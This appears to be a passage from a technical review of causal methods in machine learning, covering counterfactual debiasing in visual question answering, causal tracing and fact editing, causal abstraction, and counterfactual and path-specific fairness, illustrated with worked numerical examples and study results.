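Suppose that the image shows green bananas and the question asks for their colour. The scores below are invented, with the two image branches added together and the constant set to 0:

| Answer | Question branch | Image branches | Combined score | Score without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
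| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.049 | 0.000 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | −0.127 | −0.693 | 0.566 |

The combined score favours "yellow", because most bananas in the training data are yellow, while the difference favours "green".

Niu and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 55.1%. Training with all three branches but answering from the joint branch alone gave 48.3%, so the subtraction accounts for about 7 of the 17 points. Most of the improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 43% to 91%. On questions that asked for neither a number nor a yes or no, it rose only from 43% to 46%. Several methods that generated extra training examples reached higher overall accuracy, up to 61.7%, but they also changed the mix of answers in the training data.

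On VQA v2, where the usual answers stay the same, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.9%. The formula helps to explain the loss, because when the image supports two answers equally, the subtraction favours the one that the question makes less likely, rather than just cancelling the question's influence. If the image branches also gave "yellow" a score of 2, for example, its difference would be only 0.042, and "green" would still win by a wide margin. This preference helps if the usual answers have changed, but otherwise it lowers accuracy.

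### Locating a fact and editing it

Vig and colleagues suggested that mediation analysis could show where to intervene in a model to reduce its bias. Research on editing facts gives reason for doubt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the parts of a language model that carry a fact. One example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
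2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the original values at one word and a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

On average, restoring early and middle layers had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that inserts a new fact by changing the weights of one such layer. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had identified the right layers.

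Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit. If it does, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly, and edited each one at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer that ROME edits by default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

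There was little variation to explain, since ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for different goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override information stored at others. Tracing may correctly show where a fact is present without showing where an edit would work best. The study covered only short factual prompts and two models, the larger being GPT-J.

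Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, found a similar mismatch for gender bias between a layer's indirect effect and how much intervening on that layer reduced the bias. They asked models that process images and text whether a photograph showed, for example, a female doctor, then reversed the gender in the question and measured each layer's indirect effect on the answer. They then intervened on six layers of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, to reduce bias. The correlation between indirect effect and bias reduction was 0.33. Intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely reduced bias, while intervening on layers that process the image reduced it greatly despite their small indirect effects.

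The correlation of 0.33 is very imprecise because it comes from only six layers, so the individual mismatches are more informative. The indirect effect also measures more than bias. If the photograph shows a male doctor, an accurate model should answer "yes" for "male" and "no" for "female", so reversing the gender should change its answer. Layers that help the model recognize gender correctly would then have large effects, and changing them might not reduce bias.

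### Replacement values and choice of mediator

The measured effect of a mediator also depends on the value that replaces its own. In the earlier equation with x = 1, setting m to 0 lowers y by 7, while setting it to 0.5 lowers y by 3.5. Niu and colleagues had to choose what their network should output when it has no image. The choice determined whether their method worked at all:

| Replacement for the missing branches | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
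|---|---|
| Same constant for every answer | 55.1% |
| How common each answer was in training | 38.1% |
| Separate learned value for each answer | 27.5% |
| Original model, for comparison | 38.5% |

Mueller and colleagues compare the usual choices of replacement value for language models. A value from a contrasting input, such as "The keys" in place of "The key", isolates one difference, here between singular and plural. This choice can miss components that matter to grammar in other ways, and someone has to write the matched pairs. Setting a neuron to zero needs no pairs, but the neuron may never be zero in normal use, and later layers could then receive an input unlike any in training. The neuron's average over many texts is a safer replacement. But zero and the average both remove everything the neuron carries, which can produce misleading results. For example, disabling a neuron that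 detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "The dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

The analyst must also choose which parts of the network to treat as mediators. Mueller and colleagues describe these trade-offs:

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It carries many features at once |
| Neuron | Analysts can test each one in turn | It often responds to unrelated things |
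| Attention head | It captures links between words | It usually has several roles |
| Direction, a weighted combination of neurons | It can match a single concept more closely | There are infinitely many, so analysts must learn the weights from data |

When an analyst disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate, so the output hardly changes even though the model normally uses that head. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best mediator depends on the goal. Whole layers or neurons may be enough to find roughly where something happens, but explaining how it happens usually takes finer units, such as directions.

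The result can depend on how a study summarizes a layer. Zhao and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to a single number. With three such summaries, they attributed between 58% and 96% of the total effect to the deepest language layer. With two others, they found an indirect effect near zero.

Neurons and layers may also be the wrong units for explaining a model's decisions to the people they affect. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead builds causal graphs from readable concepts, such as a headache in a diagnosis task. The model itself names the concepts and rewrites texts to vary them. These graphs are easier to read, but they do not come from interventions on the model's internal values, so they cannot show which parts of the network carry each concept.

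### Can any explanation be made to fit?

Mediation analysis shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose that a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was the first or second person introduced, then outputs the other name. The usual test has four steps:

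1. Train a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and reserve some of these for the algorithm's intermediate variable.
2. Run the network on two sentences and copy the reserved coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

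The score is the share of swaps where the two outputs match, and training adjusts the map to raise it. Most researchers allow only linear maps, and so assume that the network stores concepts as directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that produce that answer, so the map performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

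This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for choosing names on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the score reached 100% even for networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their score during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This gives some support for preferring linear maps, but the researchers say they cannot justify the preference formally, and other work has found concepts that networks do not store linearly.

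The neuron and attention experiments on GPT-2 avoid this problem because they copy values directly, without a learned map. For methods that do learn a map, two useful controls are to run the same test on a network with random weights and to use new examples that differ more from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names that were not in the training data, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had partly memorized the training names.

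## Counterfactual fairness

A protected attribute such as race or sex can affect a prediction even if the model never receives it, because it may already have affected the person's grades, job or address. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that applies to individuals. A person's prediction should have the same distribution as it would have had if their protected attribute had been different. For every person with features x and attribute a, every other value a′ and every prediction y:

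P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Both sides of the equation condition on the same x and a because they concern the same person. Everything the attribute affects changes with it, while the background causes U stay the same. A prompt audit, by contrast, changes only the words in the prompt. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. The next section covers objections to treating race or sex as a cause at all.

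For example, let an exam score equal U − 5A, where U is unobserved ability and A is 1 for members of a group that receives worse teaching. A person with A = 1 and a score of 70 has U = 75, and would have scored 75 with A = 0. A cutoff at 72 is unfair to this person, who fails but would have passed as a member of the other group. A cutoff based on U gives this person the same result in either group.

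The fair rule has to use the protected attribute, since U = score + 5A. Hiding A from the model would leave it with only the score, which the worse teaching has already lowered.

The correction also depends on estimating the effect accurately. If the true effect is 3 points, this person's ability is 73, and adding 5 points overshoots by 2. Someone with A = 1 and an ability of 71 would score 68 and pass with a corrected score of 73. The same person would have failed with A = 0.

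### Training a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. They describe three ways to obtain such variables, which require increasingly strong assumptions:

- **Level 1:** Use only observed features that the attribute does not affect. There may be few or none.
- **Level 2:** Assume that a hidden variable, such as knowledge, helps to cause the observed features, and infer its likely values for each person.
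- **Level 3:** Assume that each feature equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and use the error terms.

With hidden variables, training has four steps:

1. Fit the causal model.
2. For each training example, draw several values of U from its distribution given that person's features and attribute.
3. Make one copy of the example for each draw, and train a model to predict the label from U and any features that the attribute does not affect.
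4. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and average the predictions.

They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and the LSAT, the law-school admission test, with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected both features, which ruled out Level 1. These were the errors on test data:

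| Method | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Ordinary, without race and sex | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Error terms | 0.918 |

To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary methods, but changing sex hardly affected them because the fitted effects of sex on grades and LSAT scores were very small. This test cannot show whether the causal model is right. They defend it by arguing that researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions.

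A fair predictor unavoidably loses some accuracy if race also affects first-year grades, because it ignores that effect. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses the resulting dilemma in lending. A business is more likely to fail if its owner faces prejudice from customers, and a lender who ignores this risk may leave the owner in debt. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, suggests spreading the risk, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

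### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two common alternatives to counterfactual fairness are defined by comparing groups rather than by what would have happened to one person. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label.

Anyone with the data can check these criteria without a causal model, but they allow some clearly unfair decisions. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving the most creditworthy half of one group and a random half of the other. Equalized odds also relies on the labels being accurate. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrest records. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are more likely to have an arrest record even if they commit no more crime, and equalized odds does not correct for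 this.

Counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance, as defined in the earlier section on penalties, with the protected attribute treated as the irrelevant feature. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues therefore implies that a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity in a causal task with confounding but no selection, and equalized odds in an anti-causal task.

A medical example shows the second case. Suppose a disease raises the level of a substance in the blood, sex affects neither the disease nor the blood level, and a dataset includes every woman and every sick man but only a random half of the healthy men. The disease is then more common among the men in the data than among the women. A predictor based on the blood level is counterfactually fair, but it violates demographic parity because it flags a larger share of men than of women. It still satisfies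 equalized odds, because it flags equal shares of sick men and sick women, and equal shares of healthy men and healthy women.

Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as fundamental and use the graph to choose between the two group criteria. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background causes are independent of the protected attribute, because a fair predictor then depends on causes that have the same distribution in every group.

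Silva accepts this for the simplest causal graph but not in general. A counterfactually fair predictor may use a feature associated with the protected attribute, as long as the attribute does not affect that feature. For example, a mother's race affects her child's race, but not vice versa. If only the child's race is protected, a fair predictor can use the mother's race and violate demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mother's race should normally be protected too.

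The argument from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness is more controversial than the reverse. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, define its output as the background variable U, and define a new predictor that returns U. Changing the protected attribute while holding U fixed doesn't change the new predictor's output, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair under this causal model.

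Silva objects that calling a number U does not make it a real background cause, and gives a counterexample. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that a person would get as a member of group 0 and of group 1. Suppose that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A predictor that returns the person's actual score satisfies demographic parity. But consider a member of group 0 with a score of 2:

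| ρ | The same person's score in group 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Nobody can measure ρ, even in an experiment, because only one of each person's two scores can be observed. Counterfactual fairness is therefore often not identifiable, even when the causal graph is known and there is no confounding.

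The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier theorem that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a given causal model, but their own result assumes the analyst can build any model. Such an analyst could certify any predictor that satisfies demographic parity as counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to real people, so Silva's version, which takes the causal model as given, is the relevant one.

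Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the law-school task and added a simple percentile rule, which moves each person from their percentile within their own group to the same percentile of the whole population. The rule had an error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. In a statistical test, the predictions of the percentile rule and Level 2 showed no detectable difference between groups, but those of Level 3 differed clearly (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵).

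Level 3 assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex. If they were, its predictions could not differ between groups. The test is therefore strong evidence against that causal model, and Level 3's lower error does not show that a fair predictor can be that accurate. The percentile rule did better than Level 2 without any causal model. For a single score, the rule is also counterfactually fair if each person would hold the same percentile in either group, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in Silva's example.

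### Selection into the data

Most work on counterfactual fairness assumes that the background causes are independent of the protected attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (2022) that researchers can normally count on this independence only in a randomized trial. In the law-school data, the assumption implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. All of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, which is especially hard to believe of men in the 1950s.

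The exam example shows how selection can mislead an analyst. Suppose that ability is spread evenly from 60 to 80 in both groups, and that only people who score at least 70 apply to college:

| | Ability of applicants | Average ability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 70 to 80 | 75 | 75 |
| A = 1 | 75 to 80 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

An analyst who sees only the applicants would estimate the effect of A as 2.5 points, when it is really 5. A predictor based on true ability would be counterfactually fair but would violate demographic parity among the applicants, because those with A = 1 are more able on average.

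Fawkes and colleagues describe an applicant with a severe disability that halves the time available for study. Anyone who reaches the applicant pool despite this is probably exceptional, but the usual model would treat an average applicant with the disability like an average applicant without it. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can account for this difference if the disability never raises anyone's score. It would rank an applicant with the disability at least as high as an applicant without it who has the same score.

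Both arguments hold in the exam example. The analyst would raise the score of an applicant with A = 1 from 72.5 to 75. The applicant would then rank above someone with A = 0 and the same original score, but the adjusted score would still be below the applicant's ability of 77.5.

### Sensitivity to hidden confounders

A hidden confounder between two features can also bias the correction. Suppose group membership lowers school grades by 5 points and affects a later test only through those grades. Each grade point adds 0.5 points to the test score, but family wealth raises both grades and test scores, so a regression that omits wealth estimates the effect as 0.6. Group membership actually lowers a person's test score by 2.5 points, but the regression predicts a drop of 3. The person's estimated error term is therefore 0.5 points higher than it would have been in the other group, so a predictor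 that uses it is not counterfactually fair.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how much this matters:

1. Fit a causal model with independent error terms, and train a fair predictor on the estimated errors.
2. Fit a second model with the same equations, but with a correlation p between the error terms.
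3. Use the second model to compute each person's counterfactual features, and measure how much the predictor's output changes.
4. Find the largest change for any correlation up to a chosen limit.

The data cannot determine p, so an expert has to judge how much confounding is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues found that even with strong confounding, the fairness of their predictors degraded less than that of ordinary predictors, whether or not the ordinary ones used the protected attribute as an input, so an imperfect correction can be better than none. However, the method assumes that each error term is additive and stays the same when the attribute changes, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1 in Silva's example. It also accounts only for correlations between the features' error terms, not for selection that links those terms to the protected attribute.

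### Bounds on unfairness in COMPAS

When the data cannot determine a counterfactual quantity, an analyst can instead calculate the range of values compatible with them. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, did this for the COMPAS reoffending score. They reduced every variable to two values, so that a score above 5 out of 10 counted as high and race was either African-American or other. Their method has three steps:

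1. Use an algorithm to infer which causal graphs fit the data, and rule out implausible arrows, such as one from a person's criminal record to their age.
2. Repeatedly sample hidden variables and structural equations that fit both the graph and the data.
3. Compute the effect of interest in each sampled model, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step is feasible because a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values. If four binary observed variables share hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough to represent any distribution of the data together with the effect of interest.

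The graph contained no causal path, direct or indirect, from race to the score. COMPAS was therefore counterfactually fair with respect to race under this graph, although African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely to receive a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute the gap to a spurious effect, which arises through common causes, and estimate that effect at 23.5 to 27.7 points. But if race has no effect on the score, the spurious effect must equal the raw gap, so the range reflects estimation uncertainty. The important conclusion, that race has no causal effect, comes entirely from the graph.

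Rho and colleagues warn that a different algorithm could produce a different graph. They also argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, because a scoring algorithm could use a proxy such as a defendant's postcode to discriminate.

The results for sex show that an average can hide opposite effects. For women with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with more prior offences and a felony charge, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points.

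The direction of age's effect depended on the measure and the group of defendants. If the score had treated defendants over 30 as younger but left their records unchanged, their chance of a high score would have risen by 3 to 45 percentage points. But for defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, the total effect of being over 30 was also an increase, of 1 to 37 percentage points across the two types of charge.

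These ranges leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models and depend on how the method samples models, so they are not strict limits.

### How current methods estimate the counterfactual

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) adjust the predictions of an existing model without retraining it. They assume a known formula can recover a person's ability from their features and protected attribute. The method then groups people of similar ability and matches the percentiles of their predictions across protected groups. Suppose the 70th percentile of predicted grades among students of the same ability is 80 for boys and 74 for girls. If there are equally many boys and girls, the method predicts a grade of 77 for both at that percentile.

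This enforces demographic parity among people of equal ability, which Generali Lince and colleagues prove is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in their setting. The result doesn't contradict Silva, because parity within each level of ability is a stronger requirement than parity overall. It also relies on a weaker kind of counterfactual, which draws new noise for the counterfactual student and so concerns students of the same ability in general, not this particular student with the same noise. Their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

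*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual fairness to conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction scores how poorly each candidate answer fits the person's features and keeps those that score below a threshold. Guldogan and colleagues compute this score for every value of the protected attribute, using the matching counterfactual features, and combine the results, for example by averaging them, so the set is the same whichever value the person actually has.

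The proof assumes that the background causes are independent of the attribute and can be calculated exactly from the features and the attribute. If the causal model is wrong, the prediction sets can still contain the true answer 90% of the time, so checking their coverage would not reveal that they are unfair.

In reinforcement learning, where a system makes a series of decisions, an error in one counterfactual can carry over to the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Each week, a system uses information such as self-reported pain to choose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. An earlier study found that Hispanic patients often reported fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the system might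 wrongly deny them calls from a counsellor.

The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of each group. If a patient's pain score of 4 is at the 60th percentile of their own group, and the 60th percentile of the other group is 5, the counterfactual score is 5. The system receives both scores in a fixed order, so the input does not show which one is real. The next week's counterfactual score is estimated from this 5 and the treatment the patient actually received. For training, the method also averages the estimated rewards over the groups, weighted by group size.

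Matching percentiles assumes that each outcome depends on a single noise term and always increases with it. Zhang and colleagues show that this assumption is weaker than additive noise because it allows the effect of group membership to differ between patients. But the method still assumes that patients would keep the same percentile in the other group, which the data cannot confirm.

The method also makes the same adjustment whether Hispanic patients underreport their pain or actually have less of it, because the basic definition of counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair. The adjustment gives these patients fairer access to counsellors if they underreport their pain, but removes a real difference in need if they have less of it.

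## Separating fair from unfair causal paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of a protected attribute on a decision. Path-specific fairness forbids only effects along certain causal paths, so someone has to decide which paths are acceptable.

Suppose that department A of a university admits 60% of its applicants and department B admits 20%, whatever their sex. If 80% of men and 20% of women apply to A, the university admits:

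- **Men:** 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
- **Women:** 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The causal graph has a direct path, sex → admission, and an indirect one, sex → department → admission. The direct path has no effect, because each department treats men and women alike. The whole 24-point gap comes from the choice of department.

The calculation does not show whether that path is fair, because three explanations fit the same percentages. Women may prefer the subject that B teaches, their schools may have steered them away from the courses that A requires, or the university may have given B few places because most of its applicants are women.

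### Splitting a disparity into parts

Now suppose that each department also admits women at a rate ten points below men's, so that A admits 50% of them and B admits 10%. The university then admits only 18% of women, and the gap grows to 34 points. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, split such gaps into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Let Y(s, D(s′)) be the decision if an applicant had sex s but chose a department as they would have with sex s′. With m for men and w for women, the formula is:

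E[Y | m] − E[Y | w] = DE − IE − SE

- **DE** = E[Y(m, D(w)) | w] − E[Y(w, D(w)) | w]. Women keep their departments, but the departments treat them as men. Here it is 28 − 18 = 10 points.
- **IE** = E[Y(m, D(w)) | w] − E[Y(m, D(m)) | w]. Departments treat women as men throughout, and only the choice of department changes. Here it is 28 − 52 = −24 points.
- **SE** = E[Y(m, D(m)) | w] − E[Y(m, D(m)) | m]. This is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone were male. Here it is zero, but it would not be if the male applicants were older and departments preferred older applicants.

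The gap is therefore 10 − (−24) − 0 = 34 points. The last two terms are subtracted because they measure the change from male to female.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct part to the US legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using the protected attribute itself. The doctrine of disparate impact covers neutral practices with unequal results, which an employer may defend as a business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this defense into a criterion that requires every part not covered by business necessity to be zero.

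Removing the overall gap is not enough to meet such a criterion. If A admitted 84% of women and B admitted 44%, the university would admit 52% of both sexes, but only because a direct advantage of 24 points offset the indirect disadvantage. A university might want that policy as affirmative action, but training a model for equal overall rates could produce it without anyone having chosen it.

### Labelling the variables

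*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes two ways of labelling variables to mark which causal paths are acceptable. The first treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, a variable that the attribute influences in an acceptable way. The second accepts all paths except those that pass through a proxy, a variable such as a name that should not affect the decision.

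If the university treats department as a resolving variable, the original example contains no discrimination. If it treats department as a proxy, changing an applicant's department must not change the decision, so A and B would have to admit the same share of applicants.

Even after an analyst has chosen the resolving variables, observed data alone cannot always show whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal graphs that produce identical data, though only one graph has an unresolved path.

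They also give a procedure for removing a proxy's influence when all effects are linear. Suppose that speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's entrance test score by 4 points, and that poorer schooling lowers the scores of minority applicants by 6 points. If home language is the proxy, the predictor should use the test score plus 4 points for applicants who speak another language at home.

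Regressing scores on language would give the wrong estimate of this correction. If 90% of the minority and 10% of an equally large majority speak another language at home, scores differ by 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8 points between the language groups. The extra 4.8 points come from schooling, which nobody had labelled as unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test the procedure on data.

### Limiting the effect along chosen paths

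Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, build the restriction into training:

1. Choose the paths that count as discrimination. This depends on the setting, since a fitness test may be a fair way to select construction workers but not accountants.
2. Express the effect along those paths as a function of the observed data.
3. Among models whose estimated effect lies within a chosen range, pick the one that fits the data best.
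4. For a new person, average over the features whose distributions the restriction may have changed, and use the person's own values only for the rest.

The fourth step is necessary because new people come from the world as it is, so their features already contain the unfair effect.

Nabi and Shpitser used the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and assumed that any effect of race through prior convictions was fair. In the unrestricted model, changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Restricting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%. The small loss depends on treating the path through prior convictions as fair. If heavier policing inflates the records of Black defendants, that path is unfair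 too, and blocking it could reduce accuracy much more.

They also predicted whether people in the Adult census dataset had high incomes. This time they blocked both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%.

### Correcting one person's data

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object that averaging over a person's features discards useful information. They instead correct the features, using the three steps for computing a counterfactual but changing the protected attribute only along the unfair paths. Suppose biased interviewers give women 5 points too few. If a woman applied to department B and received 68 points, her mark would be corrected to 73, but her department would stay the same.

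For more complex data, they train neural networks to infer a hidden variable behind each feature that needs correcting. If the model fits the data poorly, the hidden variable can absorb some of the effect of sex, so they add an MMD penalty to make the variable's distribution similar for men and women.

They first tested this on records of 4,526 applicants to the University of California, Berkeley, the real case behind the admissions example. They altered the decisions to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy. Their method reached 67.1%, close to the target of 67.9% set by a model that used only department. The drop from 71.6% is desirable because the extra accuracy came from reproducing discrimination.

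On the Adult dataset, the results depended on how long they trained the model:

| Method | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | 82% | 72% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 8,000 training steps | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 15,000 steps | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 20,000 steps | 80.6% | 74.0% |

Chiappa and Gillam note that 74.0% is no better than a dummy classifier, so Nabi and Shpitser's restricted model had also lost all its useful accuracy. Stopping earlier preserves accuracy but may leave more information about sex in the hidden variables. The dataset doesn't record what people would have earned without discrimination, so accuracy can't be used to judge which predictor is fairest.

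### When path effects are not identifiable

A hidden variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome can make a path effect impossible to compute. Suppose that half of the men who apply to department A are very able, but all of the women are, because only the most able women ignore advice to apply elsewhere. The department admits 80% of able men, 40% of other men and 60% of able women. It therefore admits 60% of each sex, even though able women are admitted at a rate 20 percentage points lower than equally able men. If nobody recorded ability, these data look the same as data from a department that treats men and women alike.

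Nabi and Shpitser suggest three remedies for when the effect along the unfair paths is not identifiable. Researchers can measure the hidden variable or a reliable proxy for it. They can restrict the combined effect of a larger, identifiable set of paths, which works only if the effects along those paths have the same sign and so cannot cancel. Or they can calculate bounds on the effect, where a method for doing so exists. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes identifiable, because the result would describe a world the analyst does not believe in.

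### Can a graph separate sex from its effects?

These methods assume that changing one mechanism in the graph leaves the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for social categories. An arrow from sex to department implies that sex exists on its own and causes people to choose certain subjects. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not an effect of sex.

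Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the link between sex and department choice to the link between being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass. Mass is one of the practices that make Catholicism what it is, but a graph with an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass would let an analyst replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue and assume that Catholicism stayed the same. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, just as a woman can apply to study mathematics, but neither choice separates the category from the practice. If they are right, the effect of sex with department held fixed has no clear meaning. Researchers would first have to describe what makes up the category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

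Changing only what the decision-maker perceives avoids part of this problem. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give the example of changing the name on a job application, and Kilbertus and colleagues likewise recommend intervening on proxies rather than on race or sex. The indirect path in the admissions example can also be interpreted without changing anyone's sex. If women applied to departments A and B in the same proportions as men, and the departments kept their admission rates, the university would admit 52% of women.

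These replies give the calculations a clear meaning but do not settle whether a path is fair. They also help little with effects that build up over a lifetime, since changing the name on an application cannot show how someone's schooling would have differed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of experiments that use altered applications.

### Do causal constraints make everyone worse off?

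Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of causal definitions. They prove that policies satisfying many of these definitions are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, which means that every stakeholder would prefer some other policy that is also available. The theorem covers path-specific fairness, counterfactual fairness and two definitions based on what would happen to applicants if the college admitted them. Its main conditions are:

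- **Shared preferences.** Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
- **Few ties.** The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no sizeable share of applicants has exactly the same value.
- **A finite number of categories.** The definition compares applicants within a limited number of categories. For path-specific fairness, at least two of these must contain members of every group.

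"Almost always" means exceptions require an exact coincidence in the data. With such preferences, the best policies set one cutoff for each group. A fairness definition imposes several equations on those few cutoffs, and usually no efficient set of cutoffs satisfies all the equations.

In a simulation with 100,000 college applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both preparation and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues blocked the path from race through opportunities directly to test scores, and required fairness among applicants with the same race and score. The only admissions policy that met these conditions was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

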